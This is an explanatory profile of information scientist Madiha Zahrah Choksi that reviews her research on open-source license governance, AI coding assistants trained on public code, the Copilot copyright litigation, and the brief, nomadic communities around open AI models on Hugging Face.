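# Madiha Zahrah Choksi: career and research on open source, open AI models and the privacy of groups

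## Who is Madiha Zahrah Choksi, and how did she come to her subject?

Madiha Zahrah Choksi is an information scientist who studies how online communities govern what they share, including the legal terms they attach to code and their expectations about who may see what. She is a postdoctoral research scientist at Columbia University's Data Science Institute and a visiting fellow at Yale's Information Society Project, a center for research on law and technology. The Columbia institute's staff page, *Madiha Zarah Choski* (the title misspells her name), lists both posts and her PhD in computing and information science from Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. Older pages list her earlier roles as a doctoral student or a librarian.

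### Open source and open models

Copyright covers computer programs much as it covers books. Unless the author gives permission, the law forbids most copying and changing of a program. A license is a legal text that grants some of that permission and attaches conditions to it. Software is open-source when its source code, the version that programmers write and read, comes with a public license that lets anyone read, use, change and share it.

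Open-source licenses set quite different conditions. The MIT License requires little more than keeping the author's notice on each copy, so a company can improve the code and sell the result without showing anyone its changes. A copyleft license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to put it under the same license, though people who keep their changes to themselves usually have no such obligation. Both kinds of license also allow a fork, which is a separate project started from a copy of an existing project's code. People who disagree with where a project is going can therefore leave and develop their own version.

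AI models fit this scheme badly. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts. People need the weights to run the model, but no one can read them the way a programmer reads source code. An open model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download, even if the developer withholds much else. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which Choksi co-wrote, set a low minimum for calling a model open-source: a public release of one checkpoint (a file of the weights saved at some point in training) and the code to load it. The report also mentioned Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download while the details of the training data stayed closed.

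The usual alternative to an open model is a hosted service, where the company keeps the weights on its own computers, answers users' queries, and can refuse any that break its terms of service. People who download an open model run it themselves, so the developer can't refuse their queries. Choksi took up open models in her later work on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish them.

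### From Toronto to the library

Choksi has a master of science from the University of Toronto and a master of arts from Columbia. She appears to have received the Columbia degree in 2019, the class year given beside her name in Columbia Magazine's *Engineers ...and Librarians! to the Rescue* (2020). As the research and learning technologies librarian at Columbia University Libraries, she helped faculty in the humanities and social sciences bring computational methods into their courses.

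A speaker biography from those years, InfoconDB's *Madiha Choksi*, shows that both of her later research interests predate her doctorate. She was looking into the legal implications of changing expectations of privacy, and she was "a strong advocate of the open source community" who favored free and open tools in her research and teaching. At that stage, though, she seems to have practiced open source more than she studied it.

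She also ran the library's 3D printing program, which briefly put her in the local news in the spring of 2020. According to amNewYork's *Columbia University librarian kickstarts 3D printing production of protective face shields*, Pierre Elias, a doctor at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital, emailed her on March 19 to ask whether the library's printers could make face shields, because hospitals were short of protective equipment. He sent a visor design that Budmen Industries, a 3D-printing company in upstate New York, had posted. Choksi reworked the design and cut the printing time by a third, to about an hour. The clear front didn't need printing, since it could be cut by hand and attached using a hole punch.

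*Columbia University Librarians Provide Guide and Design for 3D-Printable Face Shields* (Price, 2020) reposts the Libraries' own account of what followed. Choksi delivered five prototypes on March 21, and Elias then asked for 1,000. Ten more went to a nurse, who gave them to health workers around the city to test for usability and durability. The librarians released the new design with a guide, so anyone with a 3D printer and household tools could make the shields.

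How many shields came of this is less clear. Choksi and a colleague, the digital scholarship librarian Alexander Gil Fuentes, formed a consortium of local printing companies and volunteers that was to turn out thousands a day, as Columbia Magazine reported. amNewYork credited Choksi with hundreds over a matter of weeks. The first figure reads like an aim and the second like a count. (The fifty thousand a day in the magazine's article belong to Columbia's engineering school, which had its own design.)

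The emergency work proceeded roughly as open-source hardware projects do. A company posted a design, somebody else improved it, and the improved version was shared with instructions. Choksi later wrote about the licenses of such projects, but it would be too much to treat those few weeks as the start of a research program.

### Cornell Tech

Choksi earned her doctorate at Cornell Tech with a minor in law, and her two advisers match the two interests in her old biography fairly well. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher by training, works on the ethics and politics of digital technology, especially privacy. Her theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy is the flow of information according to the norms of its setting. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Helen Nissenbaum*, she has also contributed to free software, including TrackMeNot, a tool that protects people from profiling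 based on their web searches. James Grimmelmann is a law professor who studies how the laws that regulate software affect freedom, wealth and power. His topics range from search engines and digital copyright to content moderation, according to Yale FDS's speaker biography, *James Grimmelmann*.

Each of them leads a research group on the campus. Nissenbaum is the founding director of the Digital Life Initiative, which brings together researchers on the ethics, policy and politics of digital technology through a seminar and several fellowships. Civic Tech Guide's *Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech* (2022) dates the initiative to 2017. Grimmelmann directs CTRL-ALT, the Cornell Tech Research Lab in Applied Law and Technology. The two groups overlap. The Digital Life Initiative (2020) used a $2 million gift to create a fellowship in technology law and policy, and planned for the fellow to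 work under both Nissenbaum and Grimmelmann.

Yan Shvartzshnaider, one of Choksi's regular co-authors, was a visiting researcher at the initiative in 2020, when he and Nissenbaum helped organize a public meeting on contact tracing and contextual integrity. He later wrote two papers with Choksi on what happens to open-source communities when their code becomes training data for AI.

As part of her minor in law, Choksi wrote a seminar paper in the spring of 2023 for Grimmelmann's course on the law of software. She and Grimmelmann extended it into an article about four disputes over the design of open-source licenses. They presented the article that September at a symposium at Lewis and Clark Law School and posted a draft in March 2024, ahead of publication in the school's law review.

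Grimmelmann wrote in *How Licenses Learn*, the blog post that announced the draft and shares its title, that the four cases were a small fraction of those she had studied. He also wrote that Choksi, like the communities she studies, approaches legal questions "from the perspective of a well-informed non-lawyer", and that this helps a lot in understanding what is really going on when people argue over licenses. He is her adviser and co-author, which is a reason to discount the praise a little, but the description is useful. Many of the people who choose open-source licenses and argue over them are not lawyers either, and how they read a clause can decide whether they stay in a project, regardless of how a court would read it. Her work is more useful for learning what licenses mean to these people than for learning how a court would interpret them.

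### The team papers

Madiha Zahrah Choksi's first entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, is a 2022 conference panel on privacy practices. Five conference papers followed in 2024. She was the lead author of two, one on surveillance on the neighborhood network Nextdoor and one on AI coding assistants. Other people led the remaining three, as well as a 2023 workshop report. These four team papers are better evidence of the people and problems around her than of her own line of research.

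The oldest of the four papers has little to do with open source. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked how much a prediction about a person depends on chance in the training of the model. They trained 100 simple models on COMPAS, a dataset that researchers use to predict whether people will commit another offense, and changed only the random sample of training records each time. All 100 models predicted a new offense for one person in the test set, but they split evenly on another. People normally use just one model, so their prediction for the second person would in effect be random.

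The measure they built from this, self-consistency, is the probability that two models from the same procedure agree about the same person. If *B* models divide into *B*₀ predictions of "no" and *B*₁ of "yes", the estimate is

SC = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

The score is 1 when all the models agree, about 0.5 when they split evenly, and 0.7 when they split 82 to 18. In a further experiment on COMPAS, with 101 models of a more flexible type, about half of the test cases scored below 0.7 and nearly a quarter scored around 0.5. The team then designed a method that pools many models and gives no answer when they disagree too much.

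More broadly, the team found that on most of the standard datasets in research on fairness in machine learning, predictions were already close to fair between demographic groups once they took arbitrariness into account, before they applied any technique to make them fairer. This was an awkward result for the field. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues also pointed out that the models can all agree and still be wrong. Choksi was the third of nine authors. The project was mainly Cooper's, and it became a chapter of Cooper's doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024).

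The workshop report is closer to Choksi's own subject, and she was both an organizer of the workshop and one of the report's 35 authors. The first Generative AI and Law workshop met in Honolulu on July 29 and 30, 2023, with a public day followed by a day of roundtables for about forty people, mostly on intellectual property and privacy under US law. Much of the report is about misunderstandings between the two fields. Legal scholars had assumed that "pre-training" meant preparing data, when it is the first, general phase of training. Many technologists did not know that "harm" has a specific meaning in law. On privacy, the two sides at least knew that they disagreed. Computer scientists often want a definition they can calculate with, while lawyers tend to ask which norms hold in a given setting and whether somebody has broken them. The lawyers' approach is close to Nissenbaum's. The group's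 first remedy was a shared glossary, which they attached to the report.

Cooper and colleagues also discussed licensing in the workshop report. LAION, an organization that compiles very large collections of captioned images for training AI, had released its datasets under the MIT License. They wrote that this does not guarantee that anyone may use the individual images on those terms, because a license on a collection does not by itself cover the works in it that other people own. They suggested building datasets from openly licensed material, but acknowledged that attempts to train models this way had so far given mixed results. Works are also harder to remove from a trained model than from a video site, because the influence of each training example is spread through the whole model. In 2023, the methods for removing that influence were mostly impractical for deployed systems.

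The contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim in the report, so it is weak evidence of Choksi's own views on any one point. It does show which problems were under discussion in the year she released her first papers on code as training data.

The other two team papers date from 2024. With Severin Engelmann, Angelina Wang and Casey Fiesler, Choksi analyzed introductory AI courses on YouTube for *Visions of a Discipline*. She and 35 co-authors, led by Mina Lee, also produced a design space for AI writing assistants, which maps the choices open to someone building such a tool. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) cited it more than two years later.

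## How do open-source communities govern their code, and what did AI coding assistants change?

An open-source project can usually use one of the more than eighty existing licenses. People often adopt the MIT License or the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license, without much discussion. *How Licenses Learn*, the article that grew out of Choksi's seminar paper, is about the exceptions, when people in a community disagree over what their license should require and have to work out new terms.

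Choksi and Grimmelmann argue that a license has legal effect and also records what the members of a community have agreed they owe one another. These agreements go out of date as new devices appear, companies change hands, and people who joined under one understanding find themselves working under another. Somebody therefore has to maintain the license.

### Commons, publics and buildings

Much of the theory comes from outside copyright law, including Elinor Ostrom's research on commons, or shared resources. She found that people who share a resource don't necessarily use it up. The groups that managed best had clear boundaries, rules that fitted local conditions, and ways to catch violators and settle disputes. Code is easier to share than farmland because copying doesn't deplete it, but it's harder to say who belongs to an open-source community and how far its rules reach.

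The paper uses the idea of a recursive public, which comes from Christopher Kelty, who wrote a book on the culture of free software. A recursive public is a group of people who maintain the technical and legal means that let them exist as a group. The paper's example is a server in California that offered copies of Linux, the free operating system. When the server needed new hard drives, Linux users paid for them. In return, the volunteers promised to put each sponsor's name on a drive, although the drives were in a locked rack in a data center where nobody would read the names.

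The title and main image come from Stewart Brand's *How Buildings Learn* (1994), which describes two ways that buildings adapt. On the high road, a steward maintains an important building carefully and at great expense. On the low road, the occupants of a cheap building change it as they need to, for example by turning a garage into an office.

Choksi and Grimmelmann find both high-road and low-road licenses. They call the GPL, a high-road license, "the Hagia Sophia of licenses" because its stewards argue over every word. People make low-road licenses by copying an existing license, adding a line and passing it on. The Be Gay Do Crimes License is the MIT License with that instruction added as a condition, and the Death and Repudiation License forbids any living being to use the software directly. Choksi and Grimmelmann take these licenses seriously, even though they look like nonsense to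 a lawyer, because legal force is only one of the things people want from a license.

The authors prefer to compare an open-source license to a zoning code, rather than to a community's constitution as people often do. A zoning code tells people what they may build without requiring them to build anything. A copyleft condition is like a rule that neighbors must let each other into their yards, and a duty to share source code is like a duty to file building plans at city hall. The comparison works up to a point, but a zoning code binds everybody in town, while a copyright license binds only people who need its permission. This difference became much more important when companies began to train AI on the code.

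### Rewriting the GPL

The revision of the GPL is the first of the article's four cases. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the nonprofit that publishes the license, had last revised it in 1991. That version required companies to share the source code of any GPL software they distributed and barred them from adding restrictions. TiVo, which made digital video recorders, got around the purpose of these terms. Its customers could get the code and change it, but the recorders would not run the changed version, a practice programmers named tivoization.

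The FSF opened the revision in January 2006 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with 350 participants. People could comment on a public website, attend international events or join one of four discussion committees. Commenters found the first draft's short provision on the problem vague. The second draft, from July 2006, added a subsection on distributing software in forms other than source code. It required source code in a publicly documented format that anyone could unpack without a password or key. One commenter objected to having to check whether a common compression format was free of patents.

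By the fourth draft, in May 2007, the FSF had removed references to American statutes, which pleased one reader. Another still thought that a software license should not govern hardware design.

The final text of GPLv3 came out in June 2007. Anyone who distributes software under it in runnable form, in or for a consumer product, must supply the source code and "Installation Information", which is any keys or instructions a user needs to install a modified version and run it on the device.

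By then the FSF had collected 2,635 comments and held 18 public events in 12 countries. This is good evidence that people cared about the wording and that the drafters listened, but the evidence of agreement is weaker. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and had long supported the GPL, objected to a related section on digital locks, which he attributed to the FSF's "religious" tenets. The core of Linux kept the old version of the license. Choksi and Grimmelmann suggest that the falling number of comments on that section reflects growing agreement, but people may also have stopped commenting because they had lost, and the FSF kept the final decision for itself.

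The progression from draft to draft is also a little less neat than the paper suggests, because the sentence it quotes from the second draft is about how the source code is packed, which is a separate question from whether a device will run modified software.

### Office software, 3D printers and circuit boards

In the other three cases, a company controlled the project or its name. Sun Microsystems developed OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, until Oracle bought Sun in 2010. Volunteers who distrusted Oracle forked the code as LibreOffice and kept it under copyleft terms. Oracle gave OpenOffice to the Apache Software Foundation, whose license has no copyleft condition.

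MakerBot began in 2009 with openly licensed 3D printers that its customers helped to improve. In 2012 it released a model with proprietary hardware. Stratasys bought the company a year later and applied for patents on features that some users regarded as the community's work. Many of them began contributing elsewhere.

Arduino makes small programmable circuit boards whose designs anyone may copy. Two companies, Arduino LLC and Arduino SRL, fought over the name and released rival versions of the software, which left users unsure whom to trust. They ended the dispute by moving the trademark to a new holding company.

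The authors chose these cases because each combines community participation with a debate over values, so the cases can't show how often licensing works this way. The argument is also hard to contradict, because it is supported both when a community helps to write its license, as with GPLv3, and when a company shuts people out and they leave, as with MakerBot.

Arduino fits least well, since the fight was over a trademark rather than the licenses. The authors reply that independent makers put the name on their own boards to signal compatibility, so choosing a name was rather like choosing a license. That's reasonable, but their evidence for what users thought is weak, because two of the three forum comments they quote date from 2007, two years before Arduino LLC existed.

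Choksi and Grimmelmann make a similar slip over OpenOffice. They describe LibreOffice as switching back from the Apache license to copyleft, but according to the dates in their footnotes, the fork was under way in October 2010 and Oracle gave OpenOffice to Apache in June 2011. The volunteers therefore can't have left because of the license change, and distrust of the owner explains the split better. Their general point, that people treat license terms as part of what holds a community together, still stands, but the GPL case provides most of the evidence for it.

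### Code in one place

People can threaten to fork a project because they can copy its code and continue separately, but it is harder for them to leave the site where the code is kept. Most open-source code is now hosted on GitHub, a website founded in 2008 where programmers store projects and propose changes to each other's work. Microsoft bought it in 2018 for $7.5 billion.

Choksi, Mandel and colleagues (2024), in *The Emerging Artifacts of Centralized Open-Code*, trace how open-source code became centralized and how that affects the people who write it. One of their examples is npm, the main library of ready-made packages for JavaScript. In 2016 npm sided with a company in a dispute over a package name, and the programmer who lost, Azer Koçulu, withdrew more than 250 of his packages in protest. Thousands of other packages relied on one of them, which was 11 lines long. npm restored it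 without his consent. The license probably gave npm the right to do this, but no community had a say in the decision.

Most of the paper compares tools that people could build only because so much code was in one place. The paper looks like a rewritten version of *Enclosed Loops*, a 2023 preprint. Both cover the same three tools and have Choksi and Ilan Mandel as joint first authors, and some passages on the history of Linux are nearly identical. David Gray Widder joined as a co-author for the second version, while David Goedicke, a co-author of the preprint, appears only in the acknowledgments. The 2024 paper doesn't cite the preprint. The two are best treated as one study rather than as separate findings that support each other.

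**Dependabot** checks the outside packages that a project uses against a database of known security flaws, and proposes an update when it finds a match. GitHub turns the alerts on by default for public projects, and owners can turn them off. The updates make the code safer for the owners and for everybody who builds on it. Programmers can also report flaws, and GitHub's staff review the reports. Choksi and colleagues call the tool open source, but they also report that its license gave businesses only a restricted trial, so it was not open source in the usual sense.

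**Crater** is the Rust programming language team's tool for testing changes to its compiler, the program that turns Rust code into something a computer can run. Before making a change, the team uses Crater to build public Rust projects with both the old and new versions of the compiler and run each project's tests. By 2023 it drew on 561,346 repositories. If a change breaks people's code, the team fixes or withdraws the change. Projects have no official way to opt out, but anyone can read the results, and the Rust developers sometimes help repair faulty packages. Renting the computer costs about $8 a day, so other groups could run something similar.

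GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. OpenAI trained Copilot's first model, Codex, on 159 gigabytes of Python code filtered from 54 million public repositories, without asking the owners. GitHub sells Copilot by subscription, with free access for students, teachers and the maintainers of popular projects. The programmers whose code was used to train it get no credit when it makes a suggestion and have no say in how it works.

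The missing credit is one reason Choksi and her co-authors judge Copilot more harshly. The other is its effect on how projects gain contributors. A programmer with a problem used to search the web, find a project's discussions, perhaps report a bug, and sometimes end up fixing it. An assistant that answers at once removes the reason to visit those discussions. Choksi and colleagues wrote in the preprint that people worry about AI replacing developers, but "the real risk is the replacement of communities". They also repeated a warning from Codex's own developers that such a tool will tend to recommend packages that are already popular, which makes it harder for new ones to get noticed.

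The harm would come from something people stop doing, which is hard to see in the documents the team studied. They compared manuals, marketing, licenses and published statements, and in 2024 they described their method as generating hypotheses rather than testing them. A test would need counts of questions, bug reports and first-time contributions before and after programmers took up assistants. The comparison also gives little weight to the benefit many open-source programmers get from using Copilot themselves.

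In the preprint, Choksi and her co-authors doubted that Copilot would be updated quickly enough to keep pace with the projects it learned from. They dropped this argument in the 2024 paper, which describes Copilot as constantly retrained. The later version is also milder overall. It concludes that tools of this kind can strengthen open source while making it more centralized, and it treats the lack of clear rule-making as a problem for Dependabot and Crater as well as Copilot.

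### Credit, copying and opting out

In the short position paper *Whose Text Is It Anyway?*, Choksi and Goedicke (2023) discussed copyright. They saw nothing wrong with making money from open-source code, but objected to a closed product that omits the attribution many licenses require. They noted GitHub's own statement that the text of the GPL appeared 700,000 times in the training data.

Choksi and Goedicke say a proper analysis should examine four questions: which licenses allow this use, whether it counts as fair use (the American rule that allows some copying without permission), how the loss of attribution affects people's motivation, and whether personal data can leak out of the model. Their contrast between the MIT License, which permits copying, and the GPL, which doesn't permit it without attribution, needs correcting because the MIT License has its own notice requirement. The attribution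 problem therefore covers nearly all of the code.

Choksi and Goedicke reasoned that a company can't be liable for helping others infringe until someone infringes, so Copilot creates no liability until a user prompts it, and much of the risk falls on the user. In March 2026, the Supreme Court made this kind of indirect liability harder to establish. It held in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider isn't liable for its users' infringement without evidence that it intended to contribute, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). None of this settles whether the company behind Copilot infringed when it copied the code for training. Choksi and Goedicke seem to have seen this gap, because in their road map they also call for a fair use analysis of the training data.

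The paper's subtitle mentions BigCode, an open project to train language models on code, but the text never discusses it. The preprint on the three tools discusses it briefly and favorably. BigCode set out to use only permissively licensed code (code without copyleft conditions) and to let programmers opt out. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) lists a page on what people can ask to have removed from The Stack, the project's dataset, and a tool related to checking what is in it. This gives programmers more control than Copilot did, but they still have to find out about the dataset and ask for their code to be removed.

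### The Copilot lawsuit

In November 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists many claims, including fraud and interference with contracts. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of them in May 2023. The current appeal concerns section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or the terms of a license.

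Tigar dismissed those claims as well, because the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. In September 2024, he certified for appeal the question of whether copies must be identical (Sinatra, 2024, *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). The answer matters for code because assistants often produce something close to an existing program with a few names changed, and under Tigar's reading the law wouldn't cover that.

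The programmers argued in their opening brief, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), that nothing in the section's text, context or purpose requires an identical copy. The other side defended the ruling and argued that the programmers had no standing to sue because they hadn't found Copilot reproducing their code in ordinary use.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the programmers' appeal on February 11, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) described the judges as unsure where to draw the line. In *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies face skeptical panel*, Miller and Robertson (2026) thought the judges leaned against the programmers. *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World that tracks the appeal, lists the opinion as not yet announced.

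Even a court win for the programmers would address only part of the complaint that Choksi and her co-authors recorded. Several projects left GitHub over Copilot without waiting for a ruling, because they felt it had broken their trust whether or not it had broken the law. Leaving helped them less than it had helped the LibreOffice volunteers, because a project that moves away can't remove its code from a model already trained on it.

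### A copyleft license for training data

Programmers could also try writing new license terms, as the FSF did in response to TiVo. *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposed a Contextual Copyleft AI License, which would extend copyleft from the code to any generative model trained on it. The proposal comes from Yale's Digital Ethics Center, and Choksi isn't among its authors. It first appeared as a preprint in July 2025, and The Drop Times' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility* dates the journal version to February 2026.

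Under the license, a model trained on the code could count as a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one. The model's developer would then have to make key information about its architecture and training data freely available, according to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*. The license aims to give programmers more control over their code and to encourage AI that is truly open.

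Whether it would work depends on whether AI companies need permission to train on the code, a question the zoning comparison leaves out. TiVo had to copy GPL software to sell its recorders, so it needed permission, and the FSF could attach conditions to that permission for new versions. If courts decide that training is fair use, AI companies won't need permission and can ignore the conditions. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* also finds no legal certainty about how copyleft duties carry over from training data to a model's output.

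Even if training needs permission, companies could avoid the license's duties by leaving the code out, as BigCode did with copyleft code. The license would then mostly let programmers opt out of training. It would lead to open models only if programmers put it on code that AI developers can't easily do without.

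## Can open AI models support communities that govern themselves?

The software communities in Choksi's earlier work governed code they expected to keep using for years, which is why people helped to revise the GPL and forked OpenOffice. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) asked whether people gather around an AI model in the same way. Sebastian Benthall, a new co-author, works at New York University's Information Law Institute.

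They studied Hugging Face, where each model's page has a "Community" tab for asking questions, reporting problems and proposing changes. The team collected the public records of 1,122,334 models by 247,838 authors, from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 94,997 of the models (8.5%) had any discussion or proposed changes. Those models had 317,669 interactions, an average of about 3.3 each.

### How long people stay

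Activity on a model lasted 43.49 days on average. The average model had 1.96 participants, and a participant typically left one or two comments. Most models were below these averages, because a few models with long periods of activity raise them. A single comment from a bot or a latecomer can also add months to a model's measured period of activity.

Choksi and her co-authors also took the models with at least 100 days of activity, lined them up by the date of the first comment, and averaged the number of comments and contributors in each week. Both fell steeply for about 50 days and then stayed low. Part of this drop comes from the method, because every timeline starts with a comment and only later weeks can be empty. The 43-day average is also somewhat too low, because many models were only weeks old when data collection stopped.

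The team's better evidence comes from models with at least ten contributors. For each of these they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently a series rises or falls. To compute it, compare every pair of weeks. If the later week is higher in *C* pairs and lower in *D* pairs, and there are *n* weeks, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

The result is 1 for a series that always rises and −1 for one that always falls. Suppose a model has 9, 4, 5 and 1 contributors in four successive weeks. Of the six pairs of weeks, one rises (from 4 to 5) and five fall, so τ = (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67.

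Models with more than 100 contributors consistently scored below −0.3. If no two weeks tie, a score of −0.3 means that the later week is lower than the earlier one in about 65% of pairs. Larger communities therefore shrink more consistently, though not necessarily more steeply, because tau ignores the size of each change. Popular software projects, by contrast, usually last longer than obscure ones. Some of the difference between large and small communities may be an artifact, because small communities have many empty weeks, which tie with one another, and a decline is easier to detect in a busy series.

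Choksi and colleagues attribute the decline to obsolescence. Once a developer has finished training a model, outsiders can do little beyond improving its documentation, and the developer usually has more reason to use computing power on a new model than on the old one. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites earlier research that supports this part of the explanation. That research found that upkeep on Hugging Face consists mostly of managing output data and metadata, and that changes to the weights become relatively rarer later in a model's life.

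The contrast with software is less well supported, because the team didn't take the same measurements on GitHub. They compared a million models, most of them obscure, with earlier research on established software projects, but many software projects never attract a second contributor either.

### From one model to the next

People who stop commenting on a model may have moved to another. The paper's main example of this is MLX, Apple's software for running machine learning on its own chips. Among models tagged MLX, comments jump when a new model comes out, almost stop, and jump again at the next release. Many of the comments are from people who can't get a model to run on their own computer. Choksi and her co-authors call such communities nomadic, and found the same pattern in models for art, finance and role-playing. They write that for software to behave like this, a hostile fork like the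 one from OpenOffice to LibreOffice would have to happen every 50 days.

The comparison is a little exaggerated, because a new version of a program usually stays at the same address, with the same discussion attached, while a new version of a model usually gets a new page. A group that stuck with one family of models for years would therefore look like a string of short-lived groups. The paper partly answers this by pointing out that models that share a name can differ in design and training data, so a new release is more than an update.

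Successive peaks also don't prove that the same people moved from one model to the next. The team reports that a few contributors dominate the busy periods, but not how many people who commented on one model also commented on the next. They published their data and scripts, so others could check this.

Across Hugging Face as a whole, comments rose by 769% and new releases by 1,410% between the first three months of the data and the last three, while the average number of comments per model barely moved, from 2.61 to 2.75. Comments grew to 8.7 times their earlier number and releases to 15.1 times, so comments per release must have fallen by about 42%, and the average can't cover every new model. The paper doesn't define the average, but it probably counts only models with at least one comment. If so, the models that people discussed got about as much discussion as before, but their number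 grew far more slowly than the number of releases.

A few models had persistent communities. To find them, the team counted the different contributors in each week and added up the weekly counts. A model with ten people who contribute every week for ten weeks scores 100, and one with fifty people who contribute for one week scores 50. This measure favors sustained participation, but a launch that drew 200 people for one week would still score 200, twice as much as the ten regulars.

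### Process openness and use openness

Choksi and her co-authors used the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) as their starting point for comparing how people govern the persistent models. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licenses, issued version 1.0 of the definition in October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. People must also have access to the system in the form they would need to modify it.

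A model's license alone doesn't determine whether it qualifies as open. The Open Source Initiative's examples include OLMo and Grok, which both use the permissive Apache 2.0 license. OLMo counts as open, but Grok doesn't because its developer withheld the training data.

The paper therefore distinguishes two kinds of openness. **Process openness** is the release of everything needed to reproduce a model "bit-for-bit", including the training data, the weights and the random seeds. **Use openness** is freedom from restrictions on what people may do with the released model. Open-source software largely provides both, because its license permits any use and its source code shows how it works. A model's weights show much less about how it works, so its developer has to release the training data and other materials separately.

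The paper overstates the OSAID's requirements by saying they include both kinds of openness. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face downloads, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) quote the definition as requiring "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data. A developer could describe the data well enough to meet the OSAID and still fall short of process openness by keeping the data private.

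The team then sorted the most persistent models into four categories and described one model from each. The text refers to the top ten models, but its category counts add up to nine, and the table lists eleven.

| Category | Count in the text | Count in the table | Models in the table (case study in bold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process open only | 5 | 4 | BLOOM, Stable Diffusion v1-4, **OrangeMix**, ChatGLM-6B |
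| Use open only | 1 | 1 | **Whisper-large-v2** |
| Both | 1 | 1 | **Geneformer** |
| Neither | 2 | 5 | **Llama 3 8B**, QR Code Monster, Mistral 7B, XTTS-v2, Miqu |

The mismatch changes which arrangement is most common. In the text, it is to publish the process and restrict the use, but in the table it is to do neither. The table is the better guide because it classifies every model by name, and outside evidence supports at least one of the entries that the text omits. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026, *Wisconsin Law Review*) reports that Mistral, citing competition, refused to share even information about the training data for Mistral 7B.

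People had to accept Meta's terms and hand over personal details before they could download its language model, Llama 3 8B. The license bars companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially and forbids anyone to train other models on the model's output. Meta keeps the training data private. Much of the discussion was about getting access. One thread about rejected requests drew 53 replies, and some users pointed others to copies uploaded elsewhere.

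**OrangeMix** generates anime pictures. One person made it by merging versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and published detailed specifications. Its users shared prompts and creative suggestions, and asked whether they could sell the results. The paper classes OrangeMix as process open, which is doubtful. OrangeMix's maker acknowledged that many of the merged models drew on a leaked model, trained partly on images from sites of uncertain legality. People could perhaps repeat the merging, but they couldn't rebuild the merged models from their training data.

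**Whisper-large-v2** turns speech into text. OpenAI released it under Apache 2.0, which lets people use it as they like, but did not release the training data or training code. The model's community lasted, but partly as a place to get technical help. A single Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments, mostly to answer technical questions.

**Geneformer** predicts patterns in gene activity, and a researcher maintains it on behalf of a consortium. Users asked for missing code and for the original data, because the published dataset had already been processed. The maintainer replied, and outsiders contributed technical changes as well as documentation fixes. Of the four models, it most resembles an open-source software project. One case isn't enough to establish that openness led to this collaboration, because scientists have their own motives for checking and extending each other's work.

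### Why a fork gives users less power

Contributors to a software project can pressure its owner by threatening to fork it. People can also copy an open model and train it further, but Choksi and colleagues argue that this gives them little leverage, because most users will have moved to a newer model before a fork can develop its own governance.

The argument is plausible if the nomadic pattern is real. Users who can switch models every few weeks also have less need for a fork, since they can leave an owner they dislike with almost no effort. But they have no say in how the next model turns out, because few of them can pay to train one. The authors say most open models have communities of users rather than developers. These users ask for documentation, access or help, and are often grateful for whatever the company gives them.

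The authors also think that fast turnover makes process openness "much more valuable", because if a model will soon be out of date, knowing how it was built matters more than being able to use it today. In the same discussion they say that they don't rank the two kinds of openness. The statements are consistent only if the first is about the effect of turnover and not about what developers ought to do.

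Their broader conclusion, that governance suffers when communities don't last, goes beyond the evidence. The case studies document well what people argued about, but they can't show whether a longer-lasting community would have won better terms from Meta.

### Communities outside Hugging Face

The team acknowledged that many people who work on open models meet outside Hugging Face. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, talks mostly on the chat service Discord and uses Hugging Face mainly to store weights. The team also mentioned r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, and called for research on such groups.

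Lee, Howison and colleagues took up the suggestion in *Open AI in the Wild* (2026). They collected 52,518 posts from the forum from March 2023 to January 2025 and analyzed 134 of them closely. They found people building on each other's work. When one member shared a language model but couldn't afford to train larger versions, others donated the computing power and trained them.

Most of the work that lasted was on tools that run many different models, such as llama.cpp. When updates to these tools kept breaking people's setups, an experienced member forked llama.cpp to make a more stable version called KoboldCpp. So forking works in open AI where there is a lasting program to fork. These tools are ordinary software, so the example supports the contrast that Choksi and her co-authors drew, but it weakens any claim that open AI can't sustain communities.

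The study is limited because Lee and colleagues chose the threads with the most comments in each topic, which were bound to be lively. Even in those threads, the median participant commented once.

The download data also suggest that the lasting groups are organized around tools. Longpre and colleagues tracked 2.2 billion downloads through August 2025 and found a new layer of groups that repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary equipment. One of these, mlx-community, kept supplying models to the same MLX users whose comments moved from one model to the next. Together with two similar groups, it accounted for over 22% of downloads in the last year of the data.

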